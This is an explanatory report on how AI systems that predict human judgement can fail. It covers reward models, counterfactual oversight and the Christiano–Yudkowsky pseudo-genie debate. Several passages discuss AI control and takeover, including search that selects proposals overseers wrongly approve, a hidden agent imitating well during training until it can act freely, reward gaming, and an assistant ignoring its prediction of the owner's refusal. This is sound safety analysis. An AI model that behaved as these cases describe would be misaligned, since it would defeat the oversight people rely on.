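# Failure Modes of AI Systems That Model Human Judgement and Preferences

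## How an AI system comes to stand in for a person's judgement

Many AI systems act on an estimate of what a person would say, approve or prefer, instead of asking them. A chatbot drafts the answer that its user will probably find helpful. A coding agent runs a command because an automatic check predicts that the programmer would allow it. During training, a language model may write thousands of answers that no human reads, while a second model scores each one roughly as a human judge would have. The predictor is the part of such a system that makes the estimate, and a misprediction is an estimate that differs from what the person would have judged. Every predictor makes mispredictions, and it is hard to tell in advance which of them will be harmless and which few could do serious harm.

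Suppose the owner of a small firm has always approved each outgoing payment herself, including suppliers' invoices, refunds, the van lease and the occasional unexplained bill. She then installs an AI assistant that reads each request and approves or refuses it as she would. Most weeks, she now checks only the bank balance.

### Why systems predict instead of asking

AI systems usually stand in for a person's judgement because human time is expensive. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used human judgements to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. Such agents can need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far too much for a person to rate. Contractors therefore compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair. A predictor fitted to those comparisons rated everything else,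 so people judged less than 1% of what the agents did. The human labour for an Atari game came to about $36 at the US minimum wage. Human comparisons for language models cost more. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives about $500,000 as the size of a smaller contract.

Asking a person to approve each action also causes delay. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, by default asked its user to approve every file write and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this prevents users from starting a large task and walking away. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from August 2026 a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) approves actions in the user's place by default on several subscription plans. The classifier only partly predicts what the user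 would decide. It checks whether an action fits what the user intended, but it also applies its own rules about destructive and irreversible actions.

Prediction can also supply judgements that would be impractical for anyone to actually make. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 experiments, imagined this in *Approval directed agents*, an essay on Arbital, a website for explaining and debating ideas in AI alignment. His hypothetical overseer can think for hours about each of an agent's small decisions, with assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight, because he never actually has to do so.

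### Four forms of prediction

An imitator estimates what the person would do and does it. Given five years of the owner's payment records, it pays the suppliers she would pay, and pays them late if she often forgot to pay on time.

An approval-directed system estimates how highly the person would rate each available action and takes the one with the highest expected rating. It would pay the forgotten supplier on time, since the owner would approve of that even though she never managed it herself. Much of the system's appeal is that it can also take actions that would never have occurred to her, though this adds to its risk.

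A reward model is trained on human comparisons or ratings to predict how people would judge an output, and developers use its scores to train another model. The people who give these judgements are often not the people who will use that model. The company that sells the payments assistant might hire forty bookkeepers to compare ways of handling sample invoices, and the owner would then use an assistant trained on the bookkeepers' preferences.

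An AI system can infer what a person wants during a conversation or task without any history of that person. The owner types "sort out the Hartley invoice before Friday", and the assistant has to work out whether she wants to pay it, query it or dispute it.

Products mix these forms. A chat assistant may start by imitating answers that people wrote, then train against a reward model, and finally infer each user's wishes from what the user types. On Arbital, Christiano called imitators, approval-directed agents and systems that learn a user's narrow, immediate wishes "act-based agents". They follow a person's short-term preferences about what the agent does and have no long-term goal of their own. In 2015, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, discussed a related system, the "pseudo-genie" of Yudkowsky (2015), which obeys the instructions it predicts a person would give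 and rarely consults the real person.

### How a reward model is made and used

The clearest published recipe is still that of Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who built OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors saw a prompt with four to nine answers and ranked the answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, a ranking of nine yields 36. The researchers then fitted a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward $r$. The fit rests on a simple assumption about how scores relate to choices:

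$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If answer A scores one point above answer B, the formula gives a 73% chance that a judge prefers A, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings estimating the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the network until its predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

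The reward model then takes the judges' place. The model in training, known as the policy because it amounts to a rule that gives each possible output a probability, writes an answer to a prompt. The reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts at this stage and no human labels. In its basic form, the quantity that the algorithm pushes upward is

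$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the probability that the policy gives the answer and $\pi_0$ the probability that the same model gave it before this stage. The second term is a penalty, with its strength set by $\beta$, for making an answer much more likely than it was at the start. It is there because the reward is a proxy, a stand-in objective that the system optimises in place of what people value. Push far enough on a proxy and the true objective can begin to fall while the score still climbs, which is overoptimisation.

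The contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. In a test that held out one group of contractors at a time, reward models predicted the choices of people in their training data 72% of the time and those of the held-out group just under 70% of the time. The models therefore predicted a contractor's choices almost as well as another contractor would have. Yet the same contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of the untuned GPT-3 85% of the time. Many of the reward models' errors were presumably close calls, where either answer would have served, so the raw error rate is a poor measure of harm. The percentages also describe a particular group of people. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligns the model to the preferences of their labelers and researchers, and that a labeler who reads only the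 prompt may misjudge what its author wanted.

Developers have since adopted methods that tie the predictor less directly to people's judgements. Where a machine can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, the check can replace the human comparison. Elsewhere, developers often use another AI model to compare answers. Lambert notes that the balance of human and AI judgements behind the latest models is not public.

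### Which judgement the system predicts

"As the owner would" can refer to the owner's judgement now, her judgement after reflection, her preferences or her values. Her judgement now is to approve a $480 courier bill after glancing at it at half past five. Her judgement after reflection, given twenty minutes and the delivery log, would be to refuse it, because she would see that the courier had charged twice for one delivery. A preference ranks one option above another, as when she would rather pay a local supplier within a week than keep the cash for a month. A value underlies that ranking and many others, and she would defend it even where it loses her money. One of hers is that people who depend on the firm should be able to rely on it.

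The difference between preferences and values is one of degree. Arbital's *Act based agents* illustrates this with a chess move. A player may prefer to castle, to keep the bishop, to win the game, to earn respect for a research team, or to live a fulfilling life. Christiano says he does not know where the important differences fall. He is more confident that what a person would say is easier to predict after a short period of reflection. A few hours at a desk is close to ordinary life, whereas a very long period of reflection might change the person's priorities altogether.

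Predictors learn mostly from records of quick judgements, which can be a poor guide to considered ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve. It takes the first figure as a sign that many users click by reflex, though it grants that most of the requests are probably safe. Either way, a predictor that approved every request would match 97% of the recorded clicks.

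The instructions given to judges also shape the record of their choices. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when making the choices that trained the reward model, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about".

### When an error does harm

A salient misprediction is a single error that a person who saw it would immediately call badly wrong, such as the assistant sending the firm's entire balance to an account that nobody recognises. Drift is a growing gap between what the system does and what the person would want, built from steps that each look acceptable. For example, the assistant might pass a bill 2% above the quoted price because the owner once allowed that, treat the new price as normal, and pass another 2% increase the next quarter.

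Other errors come from what the predictor leaves out. Coverage is the share of a person's values and reactions that the predictor represents. An assistant has partial coverage if it tracks price, due date and supplier history but not the owner's refusal to deal with a firm that once cheated her sister. Reward models have a related problem because they combine many factors into a single score. *Lecture 8*, from the teaching material that accompanies Lambert's book, lists these factors: helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the interface the annotator used. One quality can outweigh another, and the score alone doesn't show when this has happened.

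A gap between a person's judgement and a system's prediction of it matters more when the system is under greater optimisation pressure, meaning that it searches harder for whatever scores highest under its objective. An assistant that can only approve or refuse each invoice as it arrives has two options. If it can also split, delay, combine and reroute a year's payments to maximise the owner's predicted approval, it has millions of options, and the highest-scoring one is much more likely to be one that the predictor overrates.

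Whether a given misprediction does damage then turns on three questions:

- Would the person notice it?
- Can it be undone?
- Does anything in the system search for such errors?

In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano expects that if the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent will merely behave lackadaisically and someone will soon notice, unless the overseer has approved of actions that hide the mistake. In the firm, a duplicate payment shows up on the next bank statement but a gradual shift towards one supplier does not, and an owner who has stopped reading statements may miss both.

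Some mistakes are easier to reverse than others. Anthropic's scale for rating harm in a set of coding sessions ran from 0 for overwriting a scratch file, through 7 for deleting rows from a live database, to 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. If an invoice is wrongly refused, the owner can apologise and pay it the next day. She can probably recover a payment sent twice to a supplier she knows. Money sent to a fraudster usually can't be recovered, however quickly she notices.

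Search changes how often errors occur, and which ones. Without search, a misprediction occurs only when an odd invoice happens to turn up. A system that searches goes through the options and settles on those that the predictor overrates. Christiano himself warns that an agent maximising approval might find actions that the overseer rates highly only because he does not understand them. Search can also defeat the other two safeguards. In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an imaginary wish-granting machine has a regret button, and it selects futures in which nobody presses the button, such as one in which a burning beam kills the user before he can reach it.

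A real and much milder case comes from the video game Pong. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training, the predictor captured only part of the true reward. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played the same rally over and over. The training process did find a flaw in the predictor, but the only loss was some computing time. Anyone watching could see the result, and the remedy was to keep collecting comparisons throughout training.

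### Wrong predictions and ignored predictions

An assistant can act badly even when its prediction is good. For example, it might pay an invoice that the owner would have refused. Its predictor may have wrongly put the chance of her approval at 95%. Or the predictor may have correctly put it at 5%, and the assistant paid anyway because its training had rewarded keeping the queue of unpaid bills short and given the estimate no weight. Only the first case is a modelling error, but the bank statement would look the same in both.

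More data on the owner's past decisions, or a better fit to them, would help an assistant that predicts her decisions wrongly, but not one that predicts them correctly and does not act on the prediction. The second assistant needs a change in what governs its actions. One way to tell the two failures apart is to log the assistant's prediction before each payment and compare it with what the assistant then does. Another is to ask the assistant what the owner would decide about the same invoice. If it correctly answers "refuse" but pays when the invoice comes up for real, the problem is not in its model of her. This test is imperfect, since the assistant's answer to a question may not reflect the estimate it has when it acts.

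Reward models complicate the distinction because the predictor and the acting system are separate. If a reward model overrates confident prose, a policy trained against it may state doubtful claims with confidence, even when the policy has accurate information about its user, including that this user would want to hear about the doubt. The modelling error is then in the reward model and shaped the policy during training, so questioning the finished assistant about its user would not uncover it.

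## The argument that mispredictions are mostly harmless, and the objections

In December 2015, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* about how much safer it is for an AI system to ask people for instructions than to predict those instructions. Christiano expected many wrong predictions but thought few would do serious damage. Yudkowsky disagreed, partly because he thought small errors could add up to a catastrophe. Christiano's argument relies on a scheme for supervising machines that he describes in a separate essay.

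### Consulting a person once in 100,000 decisions

The Arbital essay *Human in counterfactual loop* is about systems that trade assets, run heavy machinery or fight wars. Such a system might act alone, do what a person tells it, or act while a person watches and can override it. Christiano adds another arrangement, in which the system flips a coin whenever it needs human feedback. The coin comes up heads with a tiny probability, say 0.001%. If it does, the system sends a person the relevant context and asks for a judgement, which may arrive long after the decision. Otherwise it asks nobody. In both cases, the system predicts what the person would say if the coin had come up heads, and acts on that prediction.

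The real answers therefore give the predictor a definite event to predict and some data to learn from, without affecting the decisions that prompted them. Because the coin flip is unpredictable, the predictor has to make an estimate every time.

At 0.001%, one decision in 100,000 reaches a person. If the payments assistant made 50 decisions each working day, the owner would review one about every eight years. The figure makes more sense for one person overseeing many machines, and Christiano imagines an overseer responsible for thousands of them in a warehouse, who carefully reviews a few decisions a day. He would not cut the probability to zero, because a person who steps in once a century may have forgotten what the job is, and because the predictor needs some contact with the person whose judgement it predicts. A capable predictor would not need much contact, just as anyone who hears "Please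 be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to dropping them.

If the system rarely consults a real person, that person also has time to think for hours about each decision, as Christiano imagined his overseer doing. He suggests recording the circumstances of some decisions and testing how well machines, compared with people, predict what someone would conclude about them after long deliberation.

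Christiano accepts that a system with a weak predictor would make mistakes that a real overseer would catch, but he describes these as failures of judgement in a system that still has the overseer's preferences. Kumar (2016) reports in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* that a $50,000 grant was recommended for Christiano's work on the scheme. The project summary identifies harm from wrongly predicting the human operator as the safety problem to solve.

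### Turning a genie into a pseudo-genie

On Arbital, Yudkowsky defended a type of AI called a genie, which carries out human orders one at a time, each limited in scope. A genie can ask its users questions before and during a task, and it leaves long-range planning to them. He compared it with a "sovereign", which decides for itself what is good in the long term and does it. Christiano instead compared genies with his act-based agents, which also work on short-term objectives but predict what people would ask for instead of waiting to be told.

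To isolate that one difference, he described how to convert any genie into a pseudo-genie. He started with a genie that behaves safely when people are involved, and identified every point at which it would consult someone or let them intervene. At each of those points, the pseudo-genie consults the person with a small probability. Otherwise, it predicts the person's response and continues as if they had given it.

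A genie that handled the firm's payments might ask the owner which suppliers to pay this week, draw up a schedule, wait for her corrections and then pay. The pseudo-genie instead predicts her list, draws up a schedule from it, predicts her corrections and pays. Very occasionally, it phones her and does what she says. Each prediction depends on earlier ones, so an error in the predicted list can affect the schedule, the predicted corrections and the payments.

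Christiano thought the conversion worthwhile because consulting real people becomes impractical. A genie must consult people on every medium- or long-term decision, and they may need advice from other AI systems, which must consult people in turn. If each question raised ten more for people to answer, a single question would lead to a thousand in the third round. He wrote that the genie's only advantage seemed to be that it makes no prediction errors about humans.

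Yudkowsky replied, "Well, YES." He thought that predicting people fully and correctly was probably much harder than getting a cautious genie to make a burrito. The genie could make one without knowing what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. It would try to avoid needless effects and report any large effects it expected, so that a person could check them. It would sometimes avoid things that were fine and ask about things that didn't matter, but it wouldn't need a complete account of what people count as harm.

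Christiano doubted that this was any easier, because he saw little hope of a rule against harm that didn't rely on predicting what the user would call harmful. An assistant told to avoid needless effects on the firm still has to decide whether dropping a supplier of twenty years is one of them. But Yudkowsky's version can err on the side of caution by making an unnecessary phone call, which a pseudo-genie can no longer do once it has stopped phoning.

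### The weak claim and the strong claim

Christiano then made two claims about the pseudo-genie. The weak claim is that it will not fail catastrophically unless it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original genie would have failed catastrophically too. The strong claim is that, if the human behaves sensibly, it will not fail catastrophically unless it makes a prediction that seems obviously and badly wrong (a salient misprediction, in this report's terms) or the original would have failed too.

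The weak claim is nearly a matter of logic. If every predicted answer is what the person would have said, the two systems take the same steps and reach the same result. Yudkowsky accepted it "so long as nothing goes wrong", and one of his conditions concerns memory. A person who has actually answered 99 questions may answer the hundredth differently from a person who has seen none of them. Suppose the genie has asked the owner about 30 rush fees this month. By the thirty-first, she is annoyed and wants to know why everything is urgent. If the pseudo-genie predicts her response to an unexpected phone call, it may correctly predict that she would approve one rush fee. To behave like the original, it has to predict what she would say after being asked about the other thirty.

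Yudkowsky also expected most conversions to fail in practice, because the genies people would want to build could not reliably predict their users at the most critical moments. If a genie could do that, he thought, converting it into an acceptable pseudo-genie would take much less work than building it had. Christiano granted that no predictor is always accurate, but hoped that very powerful systems would be accurate in the situations that actually arise.

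The strong claim rules out any new disaster caused by subtle errors alone, while the weak claim would still hold if every slightly inaccurate prediction ended in disaster.

Neither claim implies that the original genie is safe. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano seemed to be assuming a solution to the whole problem of building an AI that does useful things without killing people. Christiano answered that he was arguing only that if you have a system that works well with human involvement, you can make one that works well with very little. He called this one step of about ten in his approach.

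A later theorem supports a related conclusion for imitators. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study an imitator that starts out knowing nothing and can query the person it imitates, whom they call the demonstrator. For any event that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had acted the whole time, they prove an upper bound on its probability when the imitator acts instead, even though the queries quickly become rare. The bound covers catastrophes that a sensible person would almost never cause, but it is less reassuring about outcomes that people cause fairly often, such as letting a small firm gradually become dependent on one supplier.

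### Why Christiano expected harmless failures

Christiano wrote on Arbital that the failures caused by inaccurate predictions "don't look malignant", so his confidence did not depend on predictors being accurate. Both men feared a catastrophe in which an AI skilfully pursues goals that no human shares. A system that misjudges what a person wants instead does something slightly wrong for a while, and Christiano treated this like any other mistake about a task. If the payments assistant underestimates how much the owner minds paying small suppliers late, it pays bills in the wrong order, but the error gives it no reason to hide the bank statements or stop her from correcting it.

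He said this holds only if the system correctly takes human values to be whatever humans want. The assistant that predicted the owner's refusal and paid anyway does not meet that condition, however good its predictions.

His main example was death. He expected that a pseudo-genie would not predict him giving instructions that would foreseeably lead it to kill him, except in unusual cases, such as one where he had agreed to die. Getting this right requires neither a complete account of human values nor a precise definition of dying. He asked whether losing control of one's machines, or "spawning a brooding elder god", was really subtler than dying, so that the predictor was more likely to miss it. He thought the argument needed far less than one person's ordinary understanding of another.

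He also proposed a safety margin. A classifier could flag any instruction if there is at least a 1% chance that the person would object to it vigorously. Such a filter tolerates large errors. If the true chance that the owner would object to a payment is 40% and the classifier estimates 4%, the filter still stops the payment despite the tenfold error.

Christiano asked whether Yudkowsky really thought a pseudo-genie would predict instructions that led to its user's death. Yudkowsky said yes. He agreed that, for early systems, the errors to fear were unlike those a sophisticated person makes about someone else. For later systems, he also worried that the user might die without any prediction error.

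The example of death is persuasive where a single instruction makes the catastrophe obvious. Even a crude model of the owner would predict that the owner would reject "Send the entire balance to this new account," for example. But many ways of ruining a firm involve no such instruction, and most of Yudkowsky's objections concern these cases.

### The ten barrels

Yudkowsky made his fullest reply on 31 December 2015. He began with the phrase "obviously and badly wrong", and asked who decides what is obvious. In his example, a person can look into ten barrels, but an AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth holds white balls. The AI predicts "red", and the person shouts that red is nothing like white. The error seems enormous to the person, but "red" was a reasonable guess for anyone who had only the nine earlier answers.

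The colours stand for parts of a person's values that cannot be determined from the earlier data. Suppose the owner has approved nine new suppliers. The tenth is the firm that once cheated her sister, now trading under another name. The assistant approves it, which is reasonable given her past approvals, and she is furious.

The barrels example does not refute the strong claim if "obviously wrong" means obvious to the person, as Yudkowsky said it must. The pseudo-genie made a salient misprediction, so the disaster is consistent with the claim. But the claim was reassuring because salient mispredictions seemed easy to avoid, and here a competent predictor makes one without warning. Yudkowsky thought people should be kept involved precisely because what a person finds obvious may differ from what a good modeller would infer.

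Christiano's closing comment in the thread did not take up this case or the others in Yudkowsky's reply. His earlier proposals do suggest an answer, because a predictor need not be certain. Under a simple textbook assumption, Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next barrel differs after $n$ red ones is

$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

After nine red barrels, that is about 9%, well above Christiano's 1% threshold, so a cautious system would stop and ask. After 98 red barrels it falls to 1%, and beyond that the filter lets the prediction through. A long run of routine approvals therefore gradually removes the protection. The formula also assumes that the next barrel comes from the same source as the others, which may be false in the very cases that matter.

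Other information might help more. If the owner once wrote an angry email about what happened to her sister, a predictor that reads her email could connect it with the new supplier. If she never wrote it down, more invoices won't reveal it. Actually consulting her now and then would reveal it, but only if the coin came up heads for that supplier.

### Errors that do harm only in combination

In Yudkowsky's next case, a genie puts a plan through ten human checks from different angles. A person may miss the problem on any one check, so predicting a miss is never an obvious mistake, but she would normally catch it on at least one.

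If the owner misses each check 60% of the time, independently, the chance that she misses all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, so the real genie almost always gets caught. A predictor that always gives the most likely answer predicts that she misses all ten, which removes the safeguard completely even though each prediction had a 60% chance of being right.

Yudkowsky thought this exact case unlikely. He argued that people who miss a problem at one check often miss it at the next, because the same thing hides it both times. In the extreme, the owner misses all ten checks 60% of the time and catches everything otherwise. A pseudo-genie that goes wrong here is copying a system that already failed more often than not, which is the second exception in Christiano's claims. Prediction adds more danger when the checks are more independent, so the more effort the original genie's designers put into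 making them independent, the more protection the conversion could destroy.

He was more worried about other small, systematic differences. Suppose the person would say something important in at least one round of commands out of 100. For example, the owner might ask why the firm still uses this courier. In any given round the best single guess is that she won't, but if a hundred rounds go by without the question, the result could be a disaster. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that the remark is overdue by the hundredth round, so leaving it out has become a large and recognisable error. He answered that a system with partial coverage might make that error. Whether the remark becomes overdue depends on how its chances in different rounds are related.

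The harm may also build gradually rather than arrive all at once in a hundredth round. Yudkowsky's last version was a decline over a million simulated rounds. This is pure drift, since the predictor never has to make a prediction that looks badly wrong.

Real consultations are the obvious defence. At Christiano's figure of 0.001%, there would be about ten in a million rounds, but there is a 37% chance that the first 100,000 rounds pass without one. What the person sees also matters. If the system shows the owner the latest 2% increase beside last quarter's price, she will probably approve it, as she would have approved the one before. She is more likely to notice the trend if the system shows her the price from five years ago.

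Yudkowsky traced the disagreement to a difference in outlook. He thought building an AI smarter than people without getting killed was at least as hard as building a space shuttle, which explodes if a single O-ring is at the wrong temperature. He suspected that Christiano did not share his feeling that enough seemingly minor flaws add up to certain death. Christiano agreed that they differed about the risk of catastrophe, but attributed most of their practical disagreements to different approaches to research.

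### Proposals that win approval by mistake

A separate argument is that a system could kill someone without making a prediction error. A system that looks for actions a person would approve may find one that she would mistakenly approve and that would kill her, and it would have predicted her answer correctly. Yudkowsky said on Arbital that he expected any fully specified approval-directed design to have a problem of this kind, because strong optimisation elsewhere in the system would select the extreme proposals that people wrongly accept. He also expected that Christiano would answer each example by adding a previously unstated detail, and that they would still disagree at the end.

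Christiano first replied that a pseudo-genie predicts instructions and follows them, so his 1% classifier would be applied to predicted human instructions, which nobody had tuned to get past it. He wrote that something might go wrong if some process did optimise plans to get past the classifier, but that this "should never ever happen". He also regarded the extra problems of approval-directed systems as separate from the question of whether a real person takes part, since the original genie was unsafe too if a real owner would have approved the same fatal proposal.

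This second point assumes that both systems consider the same proposals. One of Yudkowsky's conditions for the weak claim was that the conversion must not add new cases in which the system optimises against its operator. Removing the person from the loop could easily add such cases, because it also removes a limit on how hard the system can search. A genie that has to put each proposal to a busy woman can try a few a day, while a pseudo-genie with a copy of her judgement inside it could quickly try a million and keep the one that scores best.

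*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes the extreme case of this kind of search. Some possible futures meet every condition people have set and are still terrible. An unrestricted search would eventually find these "siren worlds", and people who inspected one would find it attractive. Human review would then be little help, because the search has in effect selected for worlds that pass it.

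The same concern applies to the penalty that keeps a language model close to its purely predictive starting point during training. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a penalty becomes unreliable for an advanced agent when the starting point is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy, meaning one that weighs many hypotheses about how the trusted policy behaves. The form of the penalty suggests one way this can happen. A policy that always takes an action to which the predictor gave probability $p$ incurs a penalty proportional to $\log(1/p)$. The logarithm is 13.8 for a one-in-a-million action but only 4.6 for a one-in-a-hundred action. In unfamiliar situations, the predictor is uncertain what the trusted policy would do, so it gives some probability to many strange actions, which lowers the penalty for each.

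### A predictor that suspects a simulation

Christiano named one exception to his own argument. A predictor might conclude that it is inside a simulation in which an adversarial superintelligence is about to replace the human. It would then predict what the superintelligence would say, which could be obviously and badly wrong. The strong claim allows for such a failure, but the exception undermines the idea that a predictor needs only a weak understanding of people to avoid it, because the predictor may understand people very well and still be wrong about where its data come from. Christiano set the problem aside for the rest of the discussion.

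He developed a similar idea in 2016, which Cohen and Hutter (2025) call the Cartesian demon argument and reply to in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. A good predictor considers many explanations of the data it has seen. One is that the data record what a person on Earth did. Another is that intelligent beings in some other world are broadcasting the data, hoping that a predictor is simulating their world and comparing its output with the human record. After copying human behaviour for long enough, the beings insert a well-timed "mistake" that serves their own goals. A predictor that takes the second explanation seriously will repeat the mistake.

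Cohen and Hutter answer that the second explanation is needlessly complicated. The beings would have to broadcast this exact human record out of all those they could. Specifying which world the record comes from, and where in that world someone collected it, takes as much information with the beings as without them, so a predictor that favours simpler explanations should leave them out. Otherwise, they add, people ought to believe that some demon has fed them a lifetime of observations. They report that Christiano thinks it possible, but not likely, that his argument is correct for the systems people will build, and that they have struggled to get clarity from him on one of the disputed steps.

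The paper begins with a simpler argument for the safety of imitators. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person, and training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from a person. Cohen and Hutter then rebut six counterarguments, most of which involve some part of the imitator taking over its behaviour to pursue that part's own goals.

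One objection, which Cohen and Hutter trace to Yudkowsky, is that excellent prediction requires a component that decides what to think about, and that this component would seize resources in order to predict better. They reply that the component has only ever seen its choices affect a computation, so the simplest model of its own influence doesn't extend beyond that computation. Another objection, derived from work by Hubinger and colleagues, is that a hidden agent could imitate people well during training in order to survive until it can act freely. Cohen and Hutter reply that nothing in the training teaches such an agent that its world continues after the next adjustment to the network. They add that its only useful job during training would be to let through the output of whatever part does the imitating, and "a rock could do that", so training should replace it with something simpler.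 They admit that this last point depends on the design of the network and is not conclusive.

The argument gives strong reason to doubt that predicting people well naturally leads to a takeover. It is weaker on how people would behave with powers that nobody has had. No one has ever controlled all of humanity, so the record has no examples of people using that power, with or without restraint, and an imitator would have to guess what they would do. Ruling out extinction also leaves room for serious but lesser harms. An assistant could imitate the owner well enough to pose no threat to humanity and still bankrupt her firm.

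Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to systems trained to be as human-like as possible. They consider reinforcement learning agents and other long-term planners far more dangerous, because developers train those to be as competent as possible. A language model that is trained first to imitate humans and then against a reward model does not fit neatly into either group.

### Four claims that evidence can test

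By March 2016, Christiano and Yudkowsky were discussing whether experiments could settle any of their disagreement. Christiano wrote on Arbital, about an AI told to paint all the cars pink, that he wanted people to reject plans with huge side effects and the agent to learn from the rejections. How hard such lessons are to learn would then be an empirical question. Yudkowsky (2016) feared that the answer would come too late. Tests on simple systems might not settle the disagreement, because Christiano might say that better prediction would fix any misbehaviour, and Yudkowsky might say that systems behaved well only because the tests were too much like the training and missed the part that mattered.

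That is still a fair warning about systems far more capable than any tested so far. But Christiano's case depends on four claims that can be checked against existing systems.

- Large errors are conspicuous and avoidable. Even a rough model of a person should be enough to prevent most salient mispredictions, and people should notice the rest in time to correct them. Frequent disasters that a child could have foreseen would count against this, as would obvious errors that nobody caught.
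- Small errors do not add up. Over thousands of decisions, a system's behaviour should stay about as close to what the person wants as it was at the start. Steady movement in one direction, through steps that people approve one by one, would count against it.
- Partial coverage is enough. A predictor that lacks some of a person's values should still produce results that she finds acceptable, because what it does represent rules out the worst outcomes. The test is what happens to the missing values once the system starts to optimise for the others.
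- Nothing searches for the predictor's mistakes. Christiano said that this kind of search should never happen, yet training a policy against a reward model rewards any output that the model overrates. The evidence has to show how much optimisation pressure a predictor can stand before its errors begin to dominate the results.

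## How small errors add up over many decisions

Yudkowsky's worry about a remark that someone makes once in 100 rounds has a simple version with payments. Suppose the owner objects to 1% of the payments she sees, and nothing in the requests reveals which ones. A predictor that always gives the likeliest answer approves everything. It matches her on 99% of payments but never objects. She would object at least once in 100 payments with probability

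$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

and at least once in 500 with probability above 99%. If one of those objections would have made her go through the courier's bills, the assistant has removed that check while being right 99% of the time.

### Likeliest answers and sampled answers

A predictor can instead sample, drawing each answer at random with the right probabilities. It then objects to 1% of payments and has the same 63% chance as the owner of objecting at least once in 100. It agrees with her on about 98% of single payments ($0.99^2 + 0.01^2$), slightly less often than the predictor that never objects, because its objections and hers usually fall on different payments. Anyone who compared the two predictors one decision at a time would therefore pick the one that never objects.

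Sampling works about as well as her own objections if any objection prompts someone to look over the month's accounts. But if her objection was meant to stop a particular invoice from a fraudster, the sampler stops that invoice only 1% of the time. Christiano's 1% filter would stop it, along with every other payment. To do better, the predictor needs information that distinguishes the payments, so that it can assign a 20% chance of an objection to a courier's bill and 0.1% to the van lease.

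The training method affects whether a predictor learns that a person sometimes objects. If the person objects 1% of the time, training that only counts wrong answers favours a predictor that never objects, because its error rate is only 1%. Developers usually train language models with logarithmic loss, which penalises a predictor more when it gave a lower probability to what the person actually did. A predictor that gives objections zero probability incurs an infinite penalty at the first one, and a predictor that gives them a 1% probability has the lowest average penalty. But if developers make the finished system always output its most likely answer, it will again never object.

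### Errors that cancel, accumulate or spread

Suppose the assistant also decides how much of each disputed bill to pay. Each payment is $10 more or $10 less than the owner would have chosen, with equal probability and independently of the other payments. After $n$ payments, the total error is typically about $10\sqrt{n}$ dollars. For 10,000 payments, that is about $1,000, or ten cents per payment.

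Now suppose it has no random error but always pays $1 too much. After $n$ payments the total error is $n$ dollars, which overtakes the random error at 100 payments and reaches $10,000 at 10,000. The constant error loses a significant amount of money, while the random error is harmless here despite being larger on each payment. Errors also cancel only when their effects are opposite, so wrongly refusing the van lease doesn't make up for paying a fraudster.

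An error can also change the situations the assistant faces next. Suppose the assistant pays a supplier late, which the owner never did, and the supplier starts to demand payment in advance. Her records contain no such demand, so the assistant has to guess, and a bad guess may lead to a situation even less like those in her records. Its error rate on her records is then a poor guide to its error rate in use.

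### The quadratic bound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how badly errors can add up for an imitator that learns from records of an expert. In the situations the expert meets, the imitator makes a mistake with average probability $\epsilon$ per step. It then acts alone for $T$ steps, with a loss of at most 1 per step.

Until its first mistake, the imitator meets the same situations as the expert would. The chance that it makes any mistake in $T$ steps is at most $T\epsilon$. Once it has made one, the records put no limit on how badly it does, so the worst case is that it gets everything wrong, at a cost of at most $T$. Multiplying the two gives

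$$J(\text{imitator}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost.

With an error rate of 0.0001 over 100 steps, the expected number of mistakes would be $T\epsilon = 0.01$ if mistakes left later situations unchanged. In the quadratic case, the imitator has a 1% chance of going wrong and could then make up to 100 wrong decisions, so the expected number is as high as 1. Doubling the number of steps doubles the first figure and quadruples the second.

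Some problems do behave this way. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor takes its own last output as its next input, so each mistake persists until another mistake reverses it. The paper's formula gives about 0.5 expected mistakes for the same error rate and number of steps, which is half the bound and fifty times the linear figure.

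Errors feed back less strongly in other tasks. Ross and colleagues also trained a program to read handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess at the previous letter as a small part of the input for the next. Training on correct previous letters gave 83.6% accuracy, and training on the program's own guesses raised that only to 85.5%.

### Asking about the situations the system reaches

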